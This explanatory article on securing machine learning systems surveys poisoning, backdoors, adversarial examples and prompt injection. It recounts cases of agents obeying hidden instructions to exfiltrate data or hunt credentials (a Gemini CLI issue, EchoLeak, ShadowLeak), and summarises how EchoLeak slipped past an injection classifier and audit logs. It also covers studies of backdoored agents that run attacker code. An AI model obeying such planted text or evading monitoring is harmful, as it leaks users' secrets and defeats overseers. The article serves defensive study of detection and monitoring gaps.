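# Securing machine learning systems against attacks that conventional monitoring misses

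## How learned components are attacked and what security monitoring records

Machine learning security is the protection of computer systems that contain a learned component, which is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include spam filters, car cameras that read road signs, and assistants that write software. These systems have the usual weaknesses of software and others that come from the learning. An attacker with access to the training data can change the component's behaviour, and can often find an input that the component gets wrong if they are able to choose what it receives.

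The first attacks through training data targeted security products. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates them to 2006, against software that generated signatures of computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. The taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of learning and leaves attacks on the surrounding servers and accounts to traditional cybersecurity, but an attacker can use both.

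Most organisations defend their computers with conventional monitoring, meaning intrusion detection, endpoint tools and log analysis that cover networks, files, processes and accounts. Engineers built these tools to find malicious code, traffic and logins, but an attack on a learned component can arrive as a valid photograph, a valid model file or an ordinary bug report. How much of an attack the tools miss depends on how the attack works and what the tools record.

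### The pipeline in two examples

A pipeline is the chain from data collection through training, storage and deployment to use and updating. A carmaker that builds a traffic-sign classifier goes through all of it. Its test cars photograph signs, it buys more pictures, and contractors label each one. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of security in production machine learning, lists web scraping, sensors and crowdsourcing among the usual sources of data, so some of the people who supply it may be strangers to the company. Engineers remove duplicates and broken files. Then comes training. Software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to minimise the total error over the labelled examples:

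θ* = arg min Σᵢ L(F_θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

Here F_θ is the model with weights θ, xᵢ is a photograph, zᵢ is its label, and L measures how far the model's answer is from the label. The expression does not distinguish an honest label from a false one. The engineers test the trained model on photographs kept out of training and save its weights in a file called a checkpoint. After approval, they load the checkpoint onto a chip in the car, where the classifier receives camera frames. The carmaker collects some of those frames to train the next version.

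A software company that wants a coding agent can start with a model that is already trained. It downloads an open-weight model, a language model whose developer has published the weights, and may train it a little further on its own code. It then wraps the model in a program that passes it text and carries out the commands it returns. The agent reads source files, bug reports and web pages, and runs terminal commands with the permissions of the programmer using it. The company never saw the original training data, so it has to trust the downloaded weights, whereas the carmaker has to trust photographs. The agent can also delete files or send them to someone, while a sign classifier can only return a wrong label.

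### Six attacks

Poisoning means planting or altering training examples to change what the model learns. A contractor who labels a few hundred yield signs as priority-road signs has poisoned the carmaker's data. Every photograph is genuine and every label is one the system allows, but the labels are wrong for those signs.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US road signs that read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever a particular sticker was on it. In their setup, a buyer tests the delivered model on private photographs and accepts it if its accuracy reaches some threshold a*. The attacker therefore wants a model that passes this test but gives the chosen wrong answer when the trigger is present. These goals hardly conflict, because the buyer's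 test photographs don't contain the trigger. With triggers such as a yellow Post-it note, accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. Retraining did not remove the effect. After Gu and colleagues adapted the US classifier to Swedish signs, it did 25% worse on average when the trigger was present. For the coding agent, the equivalent is a downloaded checkpoint that writes sound code until a certain phrase appears in its input.

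An adversarial example needs no access to training. The attacker alters an input, often slightly, so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. One standard recipe, the fast gradient sign method, works out how the model's error J on the correct label y changes with each pixel of a picture x. It then moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that makes the error grow:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

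An attacker can print a patch and stick it on a stop sign so that the classifier misses the sign. This works less well on real cars than laboratory results suggest. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial vehicle models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

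Wang and colleagues think one major reason is that commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the system might detect the sign. If the attack had a 90% chance of working at each of twenty independent moments, it would hide the sign on about 12% of approaches. The same design helps attacks that create a false sign, because they need to succeed only once.

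In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in content that a language model reads, and the model follows them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes an attempt in an issue opened in July 2026 on the GitHub page of Google's Gemini CLI, where anyone with an account can file one. The issue looked like a routine complaint about a crash, but its raw text also held a comment that GitHub never displays, addressed to the project's own agent for spotting duplicate issues. The comment contained an order to run a shell command that would encode the project's access token, so that GitHub's automatic masking of secrets would not catch it, and store the result in a variable with an innocent-looking name.

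Language models are vulnerable to injected instructions because they receive the developer's request, the project's files and any outside text as one stream, with no structural boundary between instructions and data. In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put 314 different malicious instructions into files of coding rules, gave two commercial assistants normal programming tasks on five real codebases, and recorded the commands that the assistants ran. Attack success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. In one run, an assistant instructed to find cloud credentials first scanned the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the home directory because the full scan was inefficient, without any help from the attacker.

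Those assistants ran on models from 2025, and an assistant has some reason to treat a rules file as instructions. Real-world attacks look rarer and weaker. Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks in issues and pull requests (proposed code changes), about one per 3.3 million items, though they searched only for text that the site hides from people. When they replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

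Model theft is the copying of a model without permission. A thief can take the checkpoint from storage or, with only a customer's access, send the model many questions and train a new model on the answers. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites the allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 model partly by training on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

A hardware fault changes the computation without changing the stored files. If one particular bit flips in the memory of the car's chip, a weight of 0.5 in the common 32-bit format becomes roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the classifier may then give nonsensical answers. A bit can flip by chance or because of an attack. A dishonest manufacturer can also build a malicious circuit, called a hardware Trojan, into the chip.

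### Signature and anomaly detection

*Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) defines intrusion detection as monitoring the events in a computer or network and analysing them for signs of a security violation. It is still NIST's final guidance on the subject, and the agency has retired a draft revision from 2012.

Signature-based detection compares each event with a list of patterns from known threats, mostly by matching strings. One of the guide's examples is an email attachment named "freepics.exe", which identifies a known piece of malware. The method is fast and works very well on known threats. It fails if the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe", and it cannot recognise an attack made up of several events that are each harmless on their own.

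String matching can work poorly against attacks written in plain language, such as prompt injection. Nakibly and Babo assembled 3,721 phrases typical of injected instructions and searched a month of GitHub text for them. After they filtered out review tools and repository owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false positives. Many were ordinary English that happened to match, and others came from security researchers quoting attacks to one another. The search would also have missed attacks that used different words or another language.

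Anomaly-based detection starts from a profile of normal activity. The system spends days or weeks measuring things such as the share of network traffic that goes to the web, the number of emails each user sends, or the load on each processor. It then raises an alert when a measurement departs too far from the profile. This can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also produces many false alarms, for instance when a large monthly file transfer did not occur during the measuring period. If the profile keeps updating itself, an attacker can begin with a little malicious activity and increase it slowly, until the profile includes it as normal. This is effectively a poisoning attack, and Scarfone and Mell described it in 2007.

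Another method, stateful protocol analysis, compares communication between machines with a model of how the protocol should run. It can flag a user who issues commands before logging in, or a username a thousand characters long, but it cannot flag an attack that stays within acceptable use of the protocol.

These methods all judge the form and quantity of activity. *Odyssey*, a report by Winder, Jubinski and colleagues (2021) from the US research organisation MITRE, gives the general reason for concern, which is that malware detectors look for abnormal execution, and an attack that alters a system's decisions is much harder to recognise. A typical backdoored sign classifier performs the same multiplications in the same order whether or not the sticker is there, and only the numbers differ. The coding agent poses a slightly different problem because its normal work includes opening shells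 and reading files, so any accurate profile of it has to be broad.

### What the logs contain

A security team usually relies on logs rather than watching events directly, so it can find an attack only if some log contains a trace of it. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) lists the data that such a team typically has. The table below groups these data with the host records that Scarfone and Mell describe.

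| Kind of log | What an entry holds | What an ordinary task by the coding agent leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Network: firewall logs, flow records, packet captures | Addresses, times and volumes; a packet capture also holds the content, unless encryption conceals it | A connection from the developer's machine to the code host |
| Endpoint: system event logs, audit logs, endpoint detection tools | Logins, running processes, files opened or changed, system calls, processor and memory use | A shell that the agent's program started, and the files it changed |
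| Application: whatever the program's developers chose to write | Often requests, errors, response times and cost | An issue fetched, some tokens used, no error |

Language models process text as word fragments called tokens, and vendors usually charge by the token. Many companies therefore have records of token use, but *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that staff collect them for operations and do not analyse them for security. A threefold rise in costs might mean that the system is handling harder tasks, or that someone is deliberately triggering expensive operations to exhaust the budget.

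For the learned component, the most useful record would be the exact input, such as the camera frame or the full text that the agent read. Standard logs usually omit it, in large part because of cost. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds full-content logging expensive at scale for long-running agents, and recommends storing identifiers, labels and hashes, with pointers to the content. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file or text. An investigator can use it to confirm that a given text is the one the agent read, but only if somebody kept the text. If an attacker later edits the hidden comment out of an issue, the investigator may have the hash but no copy of the original text to check against it.

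### The claim that monitoring cannot address these attacks

Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* that machine learning brings vulnerabilities that "cannot be addressed by traditional monitoring-based security measures".

Khalid and colleagues, who are computer engineers, divide the possible attackers by role in manufacturing. Cloud platforms rent out the machines for training. "IP providers" supply the datasets, network designs and training settings. Manufacturers put the trained model into hardware, and users operate the finished system. The paper counts 15 threat models, one for each combination in which at least one of the four is untrustworthy (2⁴ − 1). These models identify who might attack but not how. They also have no obvious place for a stranger who puts a sticker on a stop sign or files a poisoned issue, although the paper mentions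 "in-direct beneficiaries" who might manipulate inputs.

For their poisoning test they used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and LeNet, a small network from the 1990s. In the usual form of the attack, they corrupted 2,100 existing images, or 3%, with random black and white dots, and the network lost 1.8% of its accuracy. In their own version, they added 2,100 corrupted images and left the originals unchanged, and the network lost 1.3%. Both networks misclassified a poisoned 0 as an 8. On German traffic signs, with the larger network VGGNet, adding images again reduced accuracy less than altering them, by 20%. They also made adversarial examples for the sign classifier, one of which caused it to classify a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. They assumed the attacker could alter images just after the camera took them, which requires much more access than putting a sticker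 on a sign.

These results are old and come from networks that are tiny by present standards. They are also less alarming than they look. Khalid and colleagues had called an error of 0.8% on MNIST unacceptable in testing, and by that standard the network their improved attack produced would have failed an ordinary accuracy test. Gu and colleagues had shown a stealthier attack a year earlier.

The paper ends its analysis with seven research questions:

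1. How can a developer generate training data securely and keep it private?
2. How can the developer disguise the data and the training settings while someone else does the training?
3. How can the system protect the capture of data during use?
4. How can engineers secure the hardware that processes the data and runs the model?
5. How can they validate that the hardware implements the trained model correctly and fairly?
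6. How can the owner protect the model and dataset from theft?
7. How can the owner run a model securely on another company's chips?

Three of the seven concern hardware. None covers how to notice an attack in progress or what to do after one, perhaps because the people behind them had given up on monitoring.

Khalid and colleagues still recommend some form of monitoring in five of the seven rows of their table of countermeasures. They suggest communication monitors and ordinary cyber security measures against theft of a model from the cloud, by remote attack on the hardware, or from a system in use, and online monitoring against hardware Trojans. The two rows without monitoring are manipulation of training data and manipulation of inputs. The table therefore supports a much narrower claim than the one in the abstract, roughly that conventional monitoring fails when the attack consists of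 data. Even that is an inference from a list of suggestions. Khalid and colleagues never ran a monitoring tool during their attacks, so testing the claim requires staging each attack and reading the logs it leaves.

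## Testing which attacks existing monitoring can see

In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Microsoft researchers Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) advised developers to run the attacks that would harm their organisation and check that they could trace the resulting log entries back to each attack. A security team can first do a rough version on paper by listing the attacks on each stage of the pipeline, identifying what event, if any, each would leave in the team's existing logs, and marking each attack as seen, partly seen or unseen.

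Nearly every attack leaves some log entry, so an attack is marked as seen only if it leaves an entry that legitimate activity rarely produces and an ordinary rule could therefore flag. It is partly seen if only some of its steps leave such an entry, or if the only sign is a weak one, such as a rise in cost. It is unseen if the logs look the same as they would have without it.

### Building the list

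MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is a usable starting list. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacker behaviour against conventional systems. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* rates ATLAS as covering attacks on models and their supply chain more comprehensively than the other catalogues it reviewed.

The ATLAS list changes quickly. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the autumn 2025 version had 66 techniques and 33 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a single project then contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them about agents, and that MITRE now publishes updates monthly. A coverage table therefore needs regular revision. It also needs attacks that ATLAS lacks, because the catalogue relies on documented attacks and does not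 try to anticipate new ones (*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, 2025).

Security teams already score their coverage of ATT&CK, but the usual scores don't carry over well to attacks on machine learning systems. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) assessed 333 ATT&CK techniques partly by counting the kinds of data that could reveal each one, and called coverage thin if there were two or fewer kinds. Only 33 of the 333 had an explicit cross-reference in ATLAS. Counting also works only if more data makes an attack easier to find, and a sticker on a stop sign could fool an image classifier without changing an entry in any of twenty logs.

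The table below applies the exercise to the sign classifier and the coding agent. It assumes that both companies keep only ordinary network, endpoint and application logs. The marks are judgements based on how each attack works, and staging the attacks might change some of them.

| Stage and attack | Traffic-sign classifier | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection: poisoning | Unseen. False labels arrive from the contractor's usual account in the usual format. | Unseen. The original training happened at another company, and planted code in the firm's own examples looks like any other contribution. |
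| Training: backdoor | Unseen. The training job runs normally and the model passes its accuracy test. | Unseen. The logs hold a download from the usual site. |
| Storage: malware inside a model file | Seen. Loading the file starts an unexpected process. | Seen, for the same reason. |
| Storage: theft or replacement of a checkpoint | Seen if an intruder breaks in; partly seen if an employee with valid access does it. | The same, though theft matters only for weights the company trained itself. |
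| Deployment: bit flip in memory | Unseen, unless the chip records memory errors. | Partly seen. Many servers log memory errors, but not which weight changed. |
| Use: hostile input | Unseen. The camera frame is valid, and a missed sign leaves no entry. | Partly seen. The poisoned issue looks ordinary, but the command it causes appears in the endpoint log. |
| Use: copying the model through queries | Unseen. A thief can buy a car and question the chip offline. | Partly seen. Token use and cost rise. |
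| Use: theft of passwords and keys | Does not apply, because the classifier can only return a label. | Seen if a rule covers the file that holds them. |
| Updating: hostile examples collected during use | Unseen. Frames of altered signs arrive with all the others. | Unseen. Bad code that a programmer accepted enters the next training set. |

Most of the attacks marked "seen" involve a break-in or malicious code, and some existing rules need only an ATLAS tag. For example, Sysdig's *Understand AI Threats with MITRE ATLAS* includes an ordinary rule for unsecured credentials tagged with both an ATT&CK and an ATLAS number. The "seen" mark is still optimistic, because detection platforms can find only what someone has written a rule for, and according to *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026), rules in practice cover only a fraction of ATT&CK techniques.

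In the table, attacks on the agent are more visible to existing monitoring than attacks on the classifier because the agent usually has to run a command or open a connection to cause harm, and existing tools record both.

### Why the gaps occur

Conventional software protects itself by rejecting malformed input. A web form, for instance, strips out characters that could alter a database query. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), which draws on an exploration with full access to deployed systems that had millions of users, reports that for many machine learning systems nobody has defined what a valid input is. The paper argues that a car should ignore painted, printed or projected pictures of road signs. But the large image collections used for training do not label such pictures separately from real objects, so a model trained on them learns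 to detect both.

A model processes a hostile input with its usual code, so endpoint tools have no malicious program to find. Signatures fail as soon as the attacker changes an adversarial sticker or rewords an injected instruction.

A monitor could still compare the component's behaviour with a written specification, if there were one. A payroll program has a specification, but the sign classifier has a large set of labelled photographs and no rule for a sign half covered in snow, and the agent's instructions may be as loose as "fix this bug".

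Even an obviously wrong answer is weak evidence of an attack, because models also make mistakes on unaltered inputs. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trained a standard image classifier that got 7% of unaltered test pictures wrong. If a self-driving car misses a stop sign, an attacker may have put a sticker on the sign, but glare or an unusual viewing angle is usually a more likely cause.

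### EchoLeak through a defender's logs

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could extract data from Copilot by sending one email. The researchers published the flaw, called EchoLeak, in enough detail to follow each step through the logs.

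The long email had many sections so that Copilot's search would retrieve it for many different questions. Each section had its own heading, such as a guide to leave of absence, followed by the same instructions. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. A company's mail log would have recorded the email as an ordinary delivery from an outside sender.

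When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal material. The email contained instructions for Copilot to put the most sensitive information it could find into the web address of an image. Microsoft's filter removed external links in the common format but missed links in an alternative format.

The obvious place to look for this step is Copilot's audit log. According to Microsoft's documentation, each entry records the user, the time and each file or email that Copilot accessed, and flags any injection that the classifier detected. The question and answer appear only as identifying numbers, without their text. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* gives two reasons to keep such text out of a general audit log: it could expose private material to administrators, and to anyone who broke into an administrator's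 account. If the log already had these fields in early 2025, it would at best have given a defender the identifier of the hostile email, with no injection flagged.

The entry might also have been missing. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes a fault, found in July 2025, that left the audit log empty when a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. Microsoft fixed the fault in August, and *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) covers the fault and the fix. The EchoLeak email contained a rather similar instruction, never to refer to the email "for compliance reasons". Neither Ravia nor Pistachio tested whether that wording would also have left the log empty.

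The data left when the employee's browser fetched the image, without a click. Microsoft allowed images only from approved domains, but a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list would fetch any address it received, and it made the onward request to the attacker. The company's network log would have contained a connection to Teams, which office computers make all day. Encryption would normally have hidden the rest of the address, including the stolen data.

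Existing monitoring would therefore have detected EchoLeak only partly, at best. An investigator who already suspected the sender might have matched the email to a Copilot session, but no log entry gave a reason for suspicion. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) analysed the public reports but ran no experiments. They expect that scanning outgoing traffic for personal data and suspicious addresses would also have failed to stop the leak. They report that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and that there was no evidence of real attacks.

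A related attack, ShadowLeak, used hidden instructions in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker's address. The agent ran on the provider's servers, so the outgoing request might appear in neither the user's browser nor the company's endpoint logs, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The researchers who discovered the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests.

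### Why a good detector still produces mostly false alarms

A company could respond to these gaps by adding a detector that examines every request. Suppose that it receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 10 are hostile. The detector catches 99% of hostile requests and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it flags one harmless request in a thousand. Each day it raises

- 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 real alarms, and
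- 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

About 10 of some 1,010 alarms are real, or just under 1%. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 84 hours of work a day.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of requests that are hostile, t the share of hostile requests that the detector catches, and f the false positive rate, then

P(hostile | alarm) = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

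Here p is 0.00001. Raising t from 99% to 100% hardly changes the result, because the false alarms come from the 999,990 harmless requests. Reducing f matters much more. When f is 0.01%, about 9% of alarms are real. For half of them to be real, f has to fall to about p, or one false alarm per 100,000 harmless requests.

Showing that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes a lot of data. Even if a team tests the detector on 300,000 harmless requests and gets no false alarms, the team can be only about 95% confident that the true rate is that low.

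Hostile requests may also be much rarer than in this example. Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub and found about one attack per 3.3 million items. At that rate, with the original detector, only about one alarm in 3,300 would be real.

Analysts can use existing logs to filter out false alarms, even when the logs alone aren't enough to detect an attack. Suppose every hostile request leads to a connection with an unfamiliar address, while only 1% of the falsely flagged requests do. If analysts look only at alarms followed by such a connection, they would have about 10 real alarms and 10 false ones a day. An attack like EchoLeak would escape this check because its connection went to Teams, a familiar address.

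### What organisations had in place

Kumar and colleagues made their proposal after interviewing the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28.) Only five had a working knowledge of the attacks, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said of attacks on models, "This looks futuristic", and was mainly worried about targeted phishing and malware.

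Ten organisations said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, and six said model theft. None chose adversarial examples in the physical world, but no carmaker took part. Kumar and colleagues also found that many security analysts expected popular machine learning libraries to be secure against these attacks already, and that some organisations left protection against them to their cloud provider.

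The interviews predate coding agents, and the participants were probably fairly careful, since most worked in security-sensitive fields. Surveys over the next few years did not find much more concern. Eykholt and colleagues, who cite several of these surveys, write that practitioners seemed either unaware of attacks on models or unconcerned about them.

More recent signs of activity come from companies with an interest in the subject. Cunningham and Dotter list 16 companies that contributed to ATLAS, including JPMorganChase, Siemens and Lloyds Banking Group. Expel, which monitors other companies' systems, describes labelling its alerts with ATLAS techniques in *Mapping AI detections to MITRE ATLAS* and maintains that the discipline of writing good detections has not changed. Neither source measures how many attacks on a typical company would raise an alert.

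### Whether real attackers use these methods

The practitioners' lack of concern may have been reasonable. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers get past learned components with simple tactics. Most published adversarial examples, including those made with the fast gradient sign method, rely on gradient calculations.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing website detector had been uncertain about 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of those pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks such as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

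Their explanation is that attackers take the easiest route that works. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Real products also have other defenses around the model. To get past Facebook's spam detection, for example, a spammer has to get through several layers, the first of which block mass activity.

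Eykholt and colleagues ask how an attacker would get the access an attack requires. They examine a published attack in which a hospital employee hides improper access to patient records from a learned detector. The employee would need to know the detector's internal details and about 24,700 record requests a week, but would see only around 140. Anyone with that much access could probably bypass the detector altogether.

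They also reviewed four ATLAS case studies. In one, the facial recognition company Clearview AI had left code and credentials on a misconfigured server. In the other three, the attackers could query the model freely. Conventional security has remedies for both problems. In the team's tests, even simple monitoring of repeated queries caught most attacks, although it did worse when the attacker mixed in harmless queries.

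Later work on adversarial examples mostly supports this view. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks on image classifiers through cloud services worked less well than research papers had reported. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on learned intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one. Wang and colleagues' tests on commercial cars also support this view. An attacker can make drivers miss a stop sign without an adversarial example, by covering the sign with a bag.

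However, monitoring may not detect a simple attack. Evtimov and colleagues also concluded that crude attacks were more probable than adversarial examples, but found the crude attacks "just as hard to defend against". The phishing pages in Apruzzese and colleagues' study were crude but still left the detector uncertain.

The recorded cases of 2025 and 2026 make this distinction more important. EchoLeak required only English sentences and some knowledge of how links and web addresses work, with no need for gradients, and it would have left very little in a customer's logs. The 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found in the wild on GitHub were also text. Some attackers also use AI as a tool against conventional targets, where existing monitoring still applies. For example, MITRE added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to ATT&CK in October (*Updates*, 2026).

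The economic argument still holds, but it now leads to a different conclusion for the coding agent. When Apruzzese and colleagues were writing, the easy attacks mostly bypassed the model. Now an attacker can try to control an agent by filing a bug report, which is free. Many attempts will fail, and it took specialists to find EchoLeak. But because attackers prefer easy routes, a company that runs agents should expect prompt injection and need not worry much about gradient-based attacks.

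Incident counts can't show how common these attacks are, because they include only attacks that somebody noticed. If there are n attacks and each has a probability d of being discovered and reported, the chance that none is recorded is (1 − d)ⁿ. With 100 attacks and a d of 10%, that chance is about 1 in 38,000, so an empty record would be good evidence that there were fewer than 100. If d is 1%, the chance is 37%, and an empty record is only weak evidence of that. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

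Catalogues can also exaggerate the danger. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed the supposedly real-world cases in ATLAS and elsewhere, and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, where it was unclear who would want to attack. Also, d is probably not tiny for attacks that cause an obvious loss, because stolen money or a crashed car leads to an investigation even if no alarm went off. If a document is copied, nobody may ever notice.

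A company can estimate the chance that its monitoring would detect an attack by staging attacks itself. Cunningham and Dotter report that their project has written playbooks for this, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots, and plans to release the code. If a security team stages 100 injections against its coding agent without warning its analysts, and they notice three, it can replace "partly seen" in the table with a measured detection rate of 3%.

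## Checking training data for planted examples

Poisoned training data gives network and endpoint tools nothing to flag, so a company has to look for it in the data itself, preferably before training. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record where each example came from and who labelled it.
2. Store a hash of each example, so that nobody can change the contents later without being noticed.
3. Filter out examples that look planted.
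4. Train in a way that stops a few bad examples from deciding the model's answers.
5. Test the trained model on data from a trusted source.

How well these steps have to work depends on how much poison an attacker needs.

### How much poison is enough

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a share of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe. A language model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens, so an attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of them would have to plant 260 million.

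Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which ordinary text was followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but otherwise write normally. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

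The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, though, and Souly and colleagues did not check whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first phase of training, would survive the later phases that turn a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* with a more dangerous behaviour. Their trigger was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run terminal commands.

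The backdoor survived, and the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests. An average success rate of only about 8% per try could produce that figure. The attack also used 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed.

Attackers can also poison traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent read and did. Developers often train a cheap agent on traces from a stronger one. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted traces in which the agent sends private data to an outside server after seeing a trigger. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted harmful commands in the traces of coding agents, including one that deletes the user's working files.

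| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Amount that worked | Amount that failed or nearly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | 100 documents |
| Boisvert and colleagues, online shop tasks | Leaking private data | 100 traces (97% success) | 40 traces (0%), 80 traces (1%) |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web browsing | Leaking the user's goal | 454 examples (99%) | Fewer than 225 examples |
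| Hu and colleagues | Running the attacker's program | 500,000 documents (93% within 32 tries) | 2,500 documents (1.4%, with a weaker trigger) |
| Syros and colleagues | Harmful commands in unfamiliar code | About 1,200 traces (84–95%) | About 240 traces (0%) |

The two experiments on agent traces probably got different results because they used different kinds of test tasks. Boisvert and colleagues used test tasks from the same simulated shop as the training tasks. Syros and colleagues tested on five software projects not used in training. On tasks like those in training, their backdoor already worked at least 86% of the time with one poisoned trace for every four clean ones. An agent that does one narrow job may therefore be easier to poison than a general one.

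The experiments also assume different attackers. In the pretraining experiments, the attacker is a stranger who posts text on the web. In the work by Syros and colleagues, the attacker trains and publishes the model, and can use as much poisoned data as needed. In *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post from Microsoft's security researchers, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can make a coding agent run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*. To guard against a poisoned checkpoint, a company has to examine the model instead of the data.

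### Recording sources and fixing contents

Provenance is a checkable record of where data came from and what was done to it. For the carmaker, the record for each photograph would include the camera or seller, the date, and the contractor who chose the label. If one contractor turns out to be dishonest, the company can find and discard that person's labels.

The record also makes spot checks possible. Suppose a contractor has falsely labelled 3% of their photographs. If a second person relabels 100 randomly chosen photographs, the chance of finding at least one false label is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only 0.3% of the labels are false, the chance falls to 26%. One wrong label may be an honest mistake, but several yield signs labelled as priority-road signs would be a reason to check the rest of the contractor's labels.

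If the software company trains on agent traces, it needs a more detailed provenance record, because an attacker can poison the traces without directly editing the dataset. Boisvert and colleagues demonstrated this by hiding instructions in web pages and tool results that a strong agent would meet while collecting traces. The agent followed some of the instructions, and the researchers then trained a smaller agent on its traces. This training raised the rate at which the smaller agent obeyed hidden instructions from 17% to 100% in the shop tests and from 41% to 92% in the web tests. Recording these traces only as "collected in-house" would not have revealed the problem, so the record should include every site and tool that the agent used.

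Hashes address a different weakness, which is that pictures can be replaced after a dataset is published. Large image datasets often contain only captions and web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some of those addresses pointed to expired domains, which anyone could buy and use to put new pictures at the old addresses. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images.

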